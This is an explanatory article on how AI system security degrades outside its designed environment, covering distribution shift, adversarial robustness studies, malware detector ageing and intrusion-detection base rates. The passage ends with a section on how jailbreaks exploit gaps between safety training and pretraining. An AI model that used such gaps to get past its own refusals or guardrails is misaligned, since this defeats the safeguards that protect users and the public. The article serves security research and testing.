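# AI system security outside the designed environment: how it degrades, how to test it and what assessment frameworks require

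## What a designed environment is, and how a system leaves it

The security of an AI system is its ability to resist deliberate attack, whether the attacker wants to fool the system, extract secrets from it, use it for a forbidden purpose or stop it working. Developers build and test a system with particular data, for particular users, on particular equipment, and with some idea of who might attack it. Together, these conditions are the system's *designed environment*. When the system runs under other conditions, the test results may no longer apply. In 2019 a European expert group included a question about unexpected environments in its checklist for AI developers.

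Security engineers were writing down such conditions well before today's AI systems. Under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the author of a product's security specification may list assumptions about the environment the product will run in, such as that administrators' consoles are in a restricted area, that users do not write down their passwords, or that nobody connects the product to an untrusted network. If an assumption fails, the product may be unable to provide all of its security functions. Evaluators treat the assumptions as true and do not test them, though they can object to one that is unrealistic for the type of product. The evaluation result therefore applies only while the assumptions hold. If one of them rules out untrusted networks, the result does not cover a product whose owner connects it to the open internet.

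An AI system depends on the same kinds of conditions. Because much of its behaviour comes from training data, it also depends on its inputs looking like that data and occurring in a similar mix. A developer can easily leave these assumptions unwritten.

### The parts of an environment

In a hypothetical case, a software firm builds a model that checks identity documents and sells it to a bank. When someone opens an account at a branch, a clerk scans their passport or identity card on the bank's scanner, and the model classifies the scan as genuine or forged. Later the bank puts the same model into an app, and customers photograph their documents at home with their own phones. The model is unchanged, but every part of its environment is different.

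| Part of the environment | In the branch | On the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Flat scans in even light | Photographs with glare, blur, tilt and cluttered backgrounds |
| Users | Clerks who scan documents every day | Customers, most of whom do it once |
| Language | Mostly domestic documents, in one script | More foreign documents, in several scripts |
| Hardware | One type of scanner, which the bank owns and maintains | Many types of phone, which the bank does not control |
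| Connected tools | An internal network and a clerk's terminal | A public interface, and software that opens the account automatically |
| Surrounding safeguards | A clerk who handles the card and sees the customer | Only what the bank builds as a replacement |
| Expected attackers | Someone willing to hand over a forgery in person | Anyone with a phone or a computer, in any country |

Real identity checks differ along the same lines. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a fully automated remote check in which the checking organisation controls neither the location nor the devices. It also describes a trained "proofing agent" who inspects documents for signs of alteration. At the highest of its three assurance levels, designed to counter more sophisticated forgers and thieves, such an agent must deal with the applicant on site. The two lower levels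 allow unattended remote checks, provided that the organisation designs its options to give comparable assurance overall. So the bank's move to phones is not in itself a security failure, but it becomes one if the bank removes protections without replacing them with equivalent ones.

### Terms for the boundary and for the attacker

The software firm in the example is the *provider*, the party that develops a system or places it on the market. The bank is the *deployer*, the party that uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider states them in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose has legal consequences for both parties,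 and it differs slightly from the designed environment. If the firm says in its brochure that the checker works on phones, phones are part of the intended purpose even if the firm tested only scanners.

Engineers of automated vehicles use a narrower and more technical description, the *operational design domain*. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions, including weather, geography, time of day and road characteristics, under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle should detect when these conditions no longer hold, and then hand control to a driver or reach some other safe state.

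Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the idea to AI in general. Her categories are the application, the people involved, the surfaces and interfaces through which harm can come, protected characteristics (including language) and the assets at stake. She argues that without such a boundary nobody can assess a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that European aviation guidance requires an operational design domain for the machine-learning component itself. Developers must use this domain to select and prepare the training data as well as to define where the component may run.

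Khlaaf is mainly concerned with safety, which means keeping a system from harming its surroundings. She separates this from security, which means keeping hostile surroundings from harming the system. A list of weather conditions and road types does little for security, which also needs a *threat model*, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making it produce wrong results and extracting private information, with misuse as a further goal against generative systems. Attackers' capabilities range from control over the training data to simple *query access*, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. Their knowledge ranges from "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the model, to "black-box" attackers, who know almost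 nothing. Common Criteria describes attackers by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. A change of environment most obviously affects opportunity, since a forger who once had a single visit to a branch can now work from home using the app.

*Security performance* is how well a system resists deliberate attack, measured against a stated attacker. Researchers most often express it as an *attack success rate*:

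attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

An attack success rate means little without the threat model behind it, and even a low rate per attempt can give an attacker a high chance of success over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 2%, an attacker who gets fifty tries has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent. A poor forgery may fail on every try, while an *adaptive attacker*, who changes method in response to the defence, may do better with each one. The model's measured rate does not account for any limit on the number of tries, which is a property of the environment.

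### Three kinds of distribution shift

Of all the parts of an environment, machine-learning researchers have studied the input data most closely. Write x for an input, such as the details of a card payment, and y for the correct answer, here "fraud" or "honest". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

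Here p(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given input, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the p(x, y) of the training or test data and the p(x, y) of the data the model receives in use. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a widely used scheme, proposed by Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012, that divides these shifts into three types.

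In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose habits vary with the season while fraudsters behave as before. The shift would not harm a model that knew p(y | x) perfectly, but a real model has learned it only for inputs like those in its training data, and in December shoppers make kinds of purchases that were rare there. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) produces the same effect in images by adding blur, noise or colour changes and leaving the labels alone, much like what happens when passports are photographed with a phone instead of scanned.

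In *prior probability shift*, also called label shift, the share of each class changes. For example, fraud becomes more or less common but looks the same as before, so p(x | y) holds. Suppose a filter flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, nearly half of the flagged payments are fraud. If the rate drops to one in a thousand, only about 8% of them are. The filter misses 10% of fraudulent payments in both cases, but at the lower rate the staff who review the alarms see mostly false ones and may stop looking carefully.

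In *concept shift*, p(y | x) changes because the meaning of the inputs changes, not merely the class shares, so the same input now has a different correct answer. If fraudsters learn to imitate a subscription, a small monthly payment that was almost certainly honest becomes a likely fraud, and a model cannot learn this from old data, however much there is. The card-fraud survey finds this type of shift more often than the others in the literature it reviews. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest type for any learning system, since the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind.

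Papers use these terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y), so a claim that a defence withstands concept drift may refer to a change that is much easier to handle than a change in the correct answers. Real moves to a new environment also tend to combine several types of change. The bank's app brings new image quality, probably a different share of forgeries, and a different mixture of countries and document types. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this last change separately as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change.

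Shifts can start without anyone deciding to move the system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, lists dirt on a sensor and an update to the sensor's software as causes. The extreme case is an *out-of-distribution input*, which is unlike anything in the model's training data. According to the chapter, models cannot reliably recognise such inputs.

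### Accuracy and security can part ways

A distribution shift is a change in the data that usually lowers accuracy for honest users, but it does not by itself show a loss of security. Vassilev and colleagues leave accuracy losses of this kind out of their taxonomy, which covers only failures involving an adversary. Accuracy is an average over the inputs people happen to send, and an attacker's inputs are not typical of those, so accuracy and security can change independently.

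The document checker can keep its accuracy and become easier to attack. If modern phones take pictures as clear as the old scans, honest customers get the right verdict as often as before, and the bank's dashboard looks healthy. A forger meanwhile has gained the ability to try one version of a card after another in private. The opposite can happen too. Glare on the plastic may lead the model to reject many genuine cards, which is a nuisance for customers and no help to a forger, whose cards it rejects as well. (If the bank answers the complaints by lowering the threshold for acceptance, the nuisance turns into a security problem after all.)

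Ordinary inaccuracy matters for security when an attacker can find or create the conditions that cause it. Suppose the glare leads the model to accept forgeries instead, because it hides the flaw in the printing. Honest customers would meet this error only by accident and might never notice it, but a forger could cause it deliberately with just a lamp. The National Academies describe the same kind of attack on military systems, in which an adversary makes the model misclassify an object by altering the physical scene, without having to break into a computer.

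### How security is lost

The new environment can weaken the model's learned defence. The checker learned to tell forged documents from genuine ones in scanned images, and it may have come to rely on fine background lines that a scan shows sharply. A phone picture blurs those lines. Forgeries that the model would have caught in the branch now resemble genuine cards, even though the model has not changed and the forger has not improved. Learned defences are vulnerable to such changes because their support is empirical. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give, and that developers adopt many protections because they appear to work in practice. The evidence for those protections is then limited to roughly the conditions in which they were tested.

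A system can also lose protections that its surroundings provided. The clerk in the branch could feel that a card was too thin, or notice that the customer looked nothing like the photograph. Having to appear in person deterred some forgers. These protections were not part of the model, and a test of the model on stored images would not have measured them, but they still counted as defences. Common Criteria accepts reducing an attacker's opportunity or motivation as a way to counter a threat, and the National Academies treat limits on an adversary's access as the first line of defence for AI components. After the move, the bank can therefore accept more forged documents even if the model's own attack success rate stays the same.

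Finally, the new setting can give attackers new ways in. A system's *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or take data from it, and the app enlarges it. A forger can tamper with the app and feed it an image file instead of a live photograph, which removes the need for a physical forgery. An attacker can also send the public interface a long series of slightly different images to learn which details determine the verdict. The customer's phone number becomes a target too, so checks on it that would have had little point in the old branch procedure become useful. NIST advises organisations that check identities to find out how long the phone account has existed and whether the number has recently moved to a new user or device, a sign that somebody may have hijacked it.

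A single fraud may use all three openings at once, with a blurred picture, no clerk and a tampered app, but each opening needs a different repair. Training the checker on phone photographs can restore its ability to spot forged printing, but it does not bring back the clerk or stop anyone from replacing the camera's image with a file. Even if the bank retrained the model until its accuracy matched the old branch figures, the system would still be easier to attack than before.

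## How classifiers lose resistance to attack when the data change

A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into classes, as the bank's document checker sorts images into genuine and forged. Researchers have studied how changes in the data affect a classifier's resistance to attack in two settings. In image recognition, they alter pictures to fool the classifier and compare how often this works on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. These experiments define the attacker exactly but have little to do with real crime. In malware detection, researchers train a detector on old software and test it on newer programs, some of them written by criminals trying to get past such detectors. This malware comes from real attackers, but the data mix the effects of their efforts with those of ordinary changes in how people write software.

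### Adversarial risk under a new distribution

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model misclassifies it. In image research the alteration usually has to be too small for a person to notice, so experimenters cap its size. Under the ℓ∞ cap, the attacker may change every pixel, but no colour value by more than an amount ε, such as 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 cap limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

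Write Δ for the set of allowed changes, f for the model and L for a loss that measures how wrong an answer is. The *adversarial risk* of f on a distribution Q is

R(f, Q) = E over (x, y) from Q of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum is the worst error an attacker can cause on one example by adding an allowed change δ. The expected value E averages this worst error over examples from Q. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of examples on which the model is wrong or an attacker can make it wrong. The remaining share is the *robust accuracy*, which most image studies report. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged.

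Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers run the best attacks they have and count the examples the model still classifies correctly. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that applies the same four attacks in sequence to every model. The test gives the attacker full knowledge of the model.

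The usual defence is *adversarial training*. At each step the developer attacks the training examples and then adjusts the model to classify the altered versions correctly. This lowers R(f, P), where P is the distribution of the training data. It does not necessarily lower R(f, Q), because inputs that are rare under P contribute almost nothing to the average that training reduces.

Suppose 99% of the document checker's training images are scans and 1% are phone photographs, and an attacker can initially fool the model on 60% of either type. After adversarial training, the attacker's success rate falls to 30% on scans but rises to 70% on photographs. The overall rate on the training distribution falls from 60% to about 30%. In an app where 80% of images are photographs and 20% are scans, it rises from 60% to 62%.

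Risk can also increase on inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Adversarial training is meant to leave a margin around each training example, so that no change within the cap can move it across the boundary between "genuine" and "forged". A photograph with glare may start on the correct side of that boundary but much closer to it, so an attacker can push it across with a smaller change.

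### Robust image classifiers on unfamiliar images

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss of resistance across 706 image classifiers, 187 of them from earlier published work, in about 60,700 adversarial evaluations. The models had been trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, or on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes. The tests included 23 "dataset shifts", which changed the pictures but kept the attack used in training. Eight of these used other photograph collections with the same classes, and 15 used artificial corruptions such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. Another six tests, called "threat shifts", changed only the attack, for example by raising the cap on the size of its changes, recolouring the image or distorting its shapes.

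| Training data and attack | Average loss of robust accuracy, new pictures | Average loss, new attacks | Predicted ceiling, new pictures | Predicted ceiling, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points | 43% | 52% |

Some losses are much larger than the averages. For CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ cap, the loss was 30 points with fog and 32 with low contrast. One published training method lost 46 points with added random noise, compared with 9 for the average model. That method ranked 22nd on the original pictures and 57th when the ranking included the shifts.

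Robust accuracy falls partly because the model makes more mistakes even without an attack. The CIFAR-10 model with the best robust accuracy on the original pictures classified 93.2% of them correctly without an attack and 70.7% under attack. On the changed pictures, the figures were 76.0% and 44.4%. The share of its correct answers that stayed correct under attack therefore fell from about 76% to about 58%. If that share had not changed, robust accuracy would have fallen to about 58% instead of 44.4%. So roughly half of the 26-point loss comes from pictures that the model classifies correctly without an attack but incorrectly under attack, and a test of ordinary accuracy would miss that half.

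Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a leading model built to handle corrupted images, such as those with blur or fog. Its training for these conditions gave it almost no protection against an attacker. Its ordinary accuracy on the changed images was 83.5%, higher than that of any attack-resistant model, but its robust accuracy was only 0.5% on those images and was also close to zero on the originals.

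Under most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on the original pictures predicts robust accuracy on the new ones, and the results of the 706 models lie close to a straight line. The ceilings in the table come from extending that line to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on the original pictures. They assume that the trend continues well beyond any existing model, so they are more a warning about current methods than a forecast. For ImageNet models in fog, the line is nearly flat, and a model with ten more points of robust accuracy on the original pictures gains only about one point in fog.

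### Why other studies found that robustness carries over

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic, concluding in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* that robustness generalises to unseen domains. They trained a standard image network on several domains at once, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested it on one it had never seen, such as sketches. The results below are for adversarial training with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 2/255. The last row is for a model trained to spot tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and tested on images from another.

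| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, training domains | Ordinary accuracy, unseen domain | Robust accuracy, training domains | Robust accuracy, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 79.7% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

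Robustness fell by 12 to 22 points in four of the five cases and by 49 in the other. These losses are not obviously smaller than those in *OODRobustBench*. The two papers differ mainly in what they compare. Alhamoud and colleagues compare adversarially trained models with undefended ones, which had a robust accuracy of about zero in the unseen domain, so 57% on PACS is a large benefit that remained in that domain. Li, Wang and colleagues compare each model with its own results on familiar data, and by that measure the same 57% is a loss of 19 points. A buyer choosing between two models can use the first comparison, but someone who wants to know whether a test report from the old environment still holds needs the second.

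In *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on altered or re-collected versions of it, which fits both papers. But the correlation describes how models compare with one another and reveals little about how much they all lose. If every model kept 60% of its robustness after a shift, the correlation would be perfect even though every model had lost 40%. Something close to this seems to happen in Li, Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Averaged over new pictures and new attacks, the first model's robust accuracy falls from 70.7% to 40.1% and the last model's from 43.3% to 25.0%. The first loses far more percentage points, but both lose a little over two fifths of their original robust accuracy.

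Differences in design between the two studies probably matter as well. Li, Wang and colleagues note that one study trained models on several domains and the other on only one, and training on several exposes a model to more variety. A cap of 2 steps also means a weaker attacker than the caps of 4 and 8 steps in *OODRobustBench*. Robustness still collapsed on TerraIncognita, where ordinary accuracy also fell to 27.5%. It was unlikely to stay high there, because a model cannot withstand an attack on an image it already misclassifies.

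The hospital result is more worrying in practice because ordinary accuracy fell by only 4 points, which a hospital might well accept, while robust accuracy fell by 22. The hospital also could not have judged the danger by how different its images looked. In a related experiment, Alhamoud and colleagues used two standard scores to measure the visual similarity between the training domains and the unseen one, and found that similarity did not predict how well robustness carried over. Photographs were the least similar to the other domains by both scores, yet robustness carried over to them best.

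That experiment used *certified* robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given input. The guarantee remains valid in a new domain, but it may cover only smaller changes or apply to a wrong answer. On PACS, the average size of change covered by the guarantee fell by only about 6% in unseen domains. The drop in the unseen hospital was four times as large.

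### A slightly stronger shift can reverse a ranking

All these studies test a limited number of new conditions, and results at one strength of shift may not hold at the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, added random noise to images of handwritten digits, increasing it in ten equal steps. They trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to help models cope with new domains.

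With a small network, a method called CAD produced the best models at level 4, with 94.1% accuracy, just ahead of a method called Mixup at 93.2%. But Mixup led by 84.1% to 78.7% at level 5 and by 69.2% to 58.6% at level 6. The best models from ordinary training fell from 77.8% to 47.7% between levels 4 and 5. A much larger network held up better at first, then dropped from 84.0% to 54.8% between levels 5 and 6. Li, Hong and colleagues suggest this happens because some models recognise a digit by small local details, which work very well until the noise is strong enough to destroy them.

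The experiment measured accuracy on a toy problem with no attacker, so it is only indirect evidence about security. But attackers often control how strong a shift is. The forger with a lamp can add glare until the checker fails, so a test at one level of glare is weak evidence of what the forger can achieve. Averages over several strengths, including those in *OODRobustBench*, can also hide the weakness an attacker will look for, because a model that resists attack well at four strengths and fails at the fifth may still have a respectable average.

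### Malware detectors and later software

Malware authors can change a program as much as they like, provided that it still does its job. They can add harmless-looking code, hide the malicious code or rewrite the program from scratch. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) mentions an Android trojan called SoumniBot that scrambles the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, one of the main inputs to detectors. Legitimate programs also change as developers add features and the operating system gains new functions. *DRMD* (2025) describes harmless software as drifting naturally while malware adapts to resemble it. In the previous section's terms, this mixes covariate shift with concept shift, and attackers cause part of it.

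For years, published malware detectors appeared to have nearly solved the problem, with scores of up to 0.99 out of 1. The score was usually F1, which combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, and *recall*, the share of malware that triggers an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*TESSERACT* (2018) argued that flawed experiments had inflated the scores of malware detectors, and an extended version by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the argument with more data. Many researchers had pooled programs from several years and split them at random into training and test sets. A detector could therefore train on a program from 2018 and be tested on one from 2015. It would also have trained on at least one member of almost every malware family, whereas new families keep appearing in real use.

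Kan and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. All training programs must be older than all test programs. The harmless and malicious programs in each test period must come from the same period, or the detector may just learn to tell old software from new. And the share of malware in the test must match its share in the real world, which they estimate at about 10% for Android. Breaking the last rule can greatly change a result. One detector, which they trained mostly on malware, scored 0.39 when 10% of the later test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were.

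They also needed a measure that takes time into account. *Area under time*, or AUT, averages a score over the months after training. If P(k) is the score in month k and there are N months,

AUT(P, N) = 1 ÷ (N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [P(k) + P(k + 1)] ÷ 2

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7, the average of 0.8 and 0.6, which are the midpoints between successive scores. A detector with a perfect score every month would have an AUT of 1.

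The main experiment used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. Kan and colleagues rebuilt two well-known detectors: Drebin, which uses a simple linear model, and DeepDrebin, which feeds the same app information to a neural network. The detectors achieved F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 when apps from different years were randomly mixed. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following 48 months, their AUT was 0.50 and 0.49.

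Most of that loss came from missed malware. Over the four years, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 and its recall 0.39, so its alarms were usually right but it missed most malware. The decline was uneven. Drebin's score averaged 0.75 in the first three months and 0.14 in the last three, though it had partly recovered to 0.55 just before that final drop. A single AUT figure doesn't show this variation, so Kan and colleagues recommend also computing AUT over shorter windows.

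The longer test also overturned the earlier paper's finding that neural networks seemed to age better. DeepDrebin was ahead over the first two years, with 0.64 against 0.61, but over four years it had no advantage. A two-year test would have favoured DeepDrebin, much as a test at noise level 4 would have favoured CAD.

Some malware detectors degrade more slowly. A detector for Windows malware, trained on data from the first three months of 2017, had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. A detector for malicious PDF files had one of 0.97 over ten weeks, though ten weeks may be too short to show a decline. Kan and colleagues suspect that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, and that both malware and harmless files therefore change less.

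### Results from 2025 and 2026

*TESSERACT* uses Android data that end in 2018. Detectors decline at least as severely on newer collections, which run to 2025. Haque and colleagues collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, omitting 2015 for lack of data. They trained four common types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test the detectors on familiar data. They used apps from the later years to test them on unfamiliar data.

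| Average results of four detectors | Same years as training | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 95–97% | 53–59% | 42–48% |
| Malware missed | 2–5% | 51–56% | 64–70% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 3–4% | 2–5% | 1–2% |

The last row could easily mislead an operator. False alarms are the errors users complain about, and the detectors raised fewer of them in the final period than at the start. An operator who judged the detectors by complaints would have thought they were improving, even though they were missing about two thirds of the malware.

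When one malicious and one harmless app were picked at random from 2018 to 2025, the detectors still gave the malicious one the higher score 77% to 84% of the time, down from about 99% in the training years. So part of the failure lies in the threshold, the score above which a detector raises an alarm. Lowering it would catch more malware but also cause more false alarms. An operator needs recent apps with correct labels to know how far to lower it.

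These figures describe an extreme case, since no sensible company would leave a detector unchanged for a decade. The results also varied widely between years, with standard deviations of 17 to 31 points for missed malware. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, although they could not find enough malware in some years. Their F1 scores depend on this mix, so they are not comparable with those in *TESSERACT*. The shares of malware missed and of harmless apps flagged are more useful because they do not depend on the mix in the same way.

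In *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), detectors that used an app's behaviour aged no better than those that used the contents of its files, even though criminals can disguise code more easily than behaviour. The study covered 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. For each app it recorded the file contents, the behaviour in a sealed test environment and the pattern in which the app's functions call each other. On apps from the training period, one of the detectors had an F1 score of 92% with file contents, 85% with behaviour and 92% with call patterns. On apps from the most distant years, the scores were 36%, 25% and 30%.

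Combining the three sources raised the distant score to 48%. Even this score is inflated, because Kamol and colleagues report the best-performing way of combining them for each detector and period. At the shorter time gap, the combination did slightly worse than file contents alone, so its advantage depended on the size of the shift.

The most hopeful recent result comes from *Moirae* (2026), a system in which several AI agents run and explore an app, then judge whether it is malicious, without any training on labelled malware from earlier years. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021. Over the same years, the accuracy of an older detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. Some advantage is plausible because *Moirae* does not rely on patterns learned from old samples, which newer apps may no longer match.

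But the result has weaknesses. The developers ran the comparison themselves, on software that was at least five years old. If the agents rely on general-purpose models, the training data for those models may have included information about the malware of 2017 to 2021, which would break the first rule of *TESSERACT*. The system missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, even though its accuracy that year was close to 91%. Some malicious apps do nothing suspicious until a particular condition occurs, and the agents did not always trigger that condition.

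*TESSERACT*, *LAMDA* and *McNdroid* are also limited by taking their labels from existing antivirus products. An app counts as malicious if at least four products flag it and as harmless if none does, and the researchers discard apps flagged by one to three. Malware that no product flags therefore counts as harmless, and the test probably excludes many of the hardest cases. Real losses could be larger than the published ones.

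### What retraining recovers

The obvious remedy is to keep retraining the detector on recent software. Kan and colleagues recovered most of the loss by retraining Drebin and DeepDrebin every month on all new apps, which raised their four-year AUT from about 0.50 to 0.79 and 0.82 respectively. This required correct labels for 201,490 apps. They cite an older estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the apps from the four-year test period would take almost seven years.

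Retraining helps even with far fewer labels. Each month Kan and colleagues labelled only the 1% of apps whose classifications were least certain, fewer than 2,000 over the whole period, and retrained with those. AUT rose to 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin. Labelling 25% of the apps raised it to 0.76 and 0.79, close to the results of full retraining. Setting doubtful apps aside for inspection instead of classifying them also improved the scores, but it gives the same analysts more work.

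Uncertainty alone may not find the right apps to label. If malware imitates harmless software well, the detector may confidently classify it as harmless. Nobody then selects it for labelling, and the detector does not learn from it. The gains in the experiment show that the detector was uncertain about many of the apps it missed from 2015 to 2018. But a criminal who knew how the company chose its samples would have an incentive to produce more malware that the detector confidently misclassifies.

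### When attacks are rare

The fraud filter in the previous section raised mostly false alarms once fraud became rarer, although the filter had not changed. *Intrusion detectors*, which watch a computer network for signs of a break-in, face the same problem because most network traffic is harmless. When attacks are rare, a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can make a detector seem more useful than it is, which Kan and colleagues call the base-rate fallacy.

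Take a detector that catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless connections. Its developers test it on a network where 10% of connections are attacks, a share that is easier to find in a test set than in an ordinary office. A company then installs it on a network where the share is 0.1%. Of a million connections in each network:

| | Test network | Company network |
|---|---|---|
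| Attacks | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks detected | 95,000 | 950 |
| False alarms | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 91% | about 9% |

A short formula shows how strongly this prior probability shift acts. If π is the share of attacks, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

real alarms ÷ false alarms = (π ÷ (1 − π)) × (r ÷ f)

The detector determines only the last factor, which is 95 in both networks. The first factor falls from 1/9 to 1/999, so the ratio becomes 111 times smaller. To restore the old ratio by reducing false alarms alone, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, since even a rate of 100% would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

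As with the fraud filter, the share of missed attacks stays the same, here 5%, but more of the alarms that analysts read are false. An analyst who investigates 80 alarms would find about 73 attacks in the test network and 7 in the company's. If the company cannot investigate every alarm, some of the 950 detected attacks will get no response, just as if they had been missed.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate will hold on the company's network. The company's legitimate traffic will differ from the test network's, perhaps because it runs unusual software or makes its backups at night, and a detector trained on one network may flag normal traffic on another. If the false-alarm rate rose to 3%, only about 3% of alarms would be real. If it stayed at 1% but the detector missed half of the attacks, as the Android detectors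 did within a few years, just under 5% of alarms would be real.

An operator who faces too many false alarms will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, which lets more attacks through. One who worries about missed attacks can make it more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. In the Android experiments, when Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on a mixture with 95% malware instead of 10%, it missed 5,878 malicious apps over four years instead of 13,251, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891. With malware at roughly a tenth of all apps, the change added about six false alarms for each additional malicious app caught. If malware made up 0.1% of apps, it would add nearly 700.

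## How language-model safeguards weaken in new contexts

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Each classifier in the previous section did one job, but a language model can attempt almost any task a user describes, including harmful ones such as planning a fraud. Developers therefore train models to decline harmful requests, and these responses are called *refusals*. Many also add a *guardrail*, a separate model or filter that screens requests or answers. An attempt to get past these safeguards is called a *jailbreak*.

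Both safeguards come from training on examples, so they have their own designed environment. A company can take the model outside that environment just by connecting it to company files or serving customers who write in another language.

### How developers train refusals and guardrails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the stages of chat-model training to explain why refusals fail. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection, and picks up foreign languages, programming and obscure ways of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions. In safety training, people or other models judge its responses to harmful requests, and the developers adjust it to make the preferred responses, often refusals, more likely. Safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples than pretraining.

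Guardrails are often language models too. A developer *fine-tunes* a general-purpose model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case messages labeled "safe" or "unsafe". An input guardrail judges the user's request, while an output guardrail judges the answer together with the request. Guardrails can be much smaller than the models they run alongside. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions guardrails with 0.6 to 9 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

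If a system relies on both model refusals and a guardrail, a harmful request succeeds only when both fail. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and the guardrail misses 10% of those. Then 1% get through. If a new context raises both failure rates fourfold, to 40%, the share that gets through rises sixteenfold, to 16%.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. First, a model's objectives compete. It is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing it would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. The second reason is *mismatched generalization*, in which an input is unlike anything in the safety training but within the range of what the model learned in pretraining. The model is able to carry out the request, and does so because it was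 not trained to refuse requests of that form.

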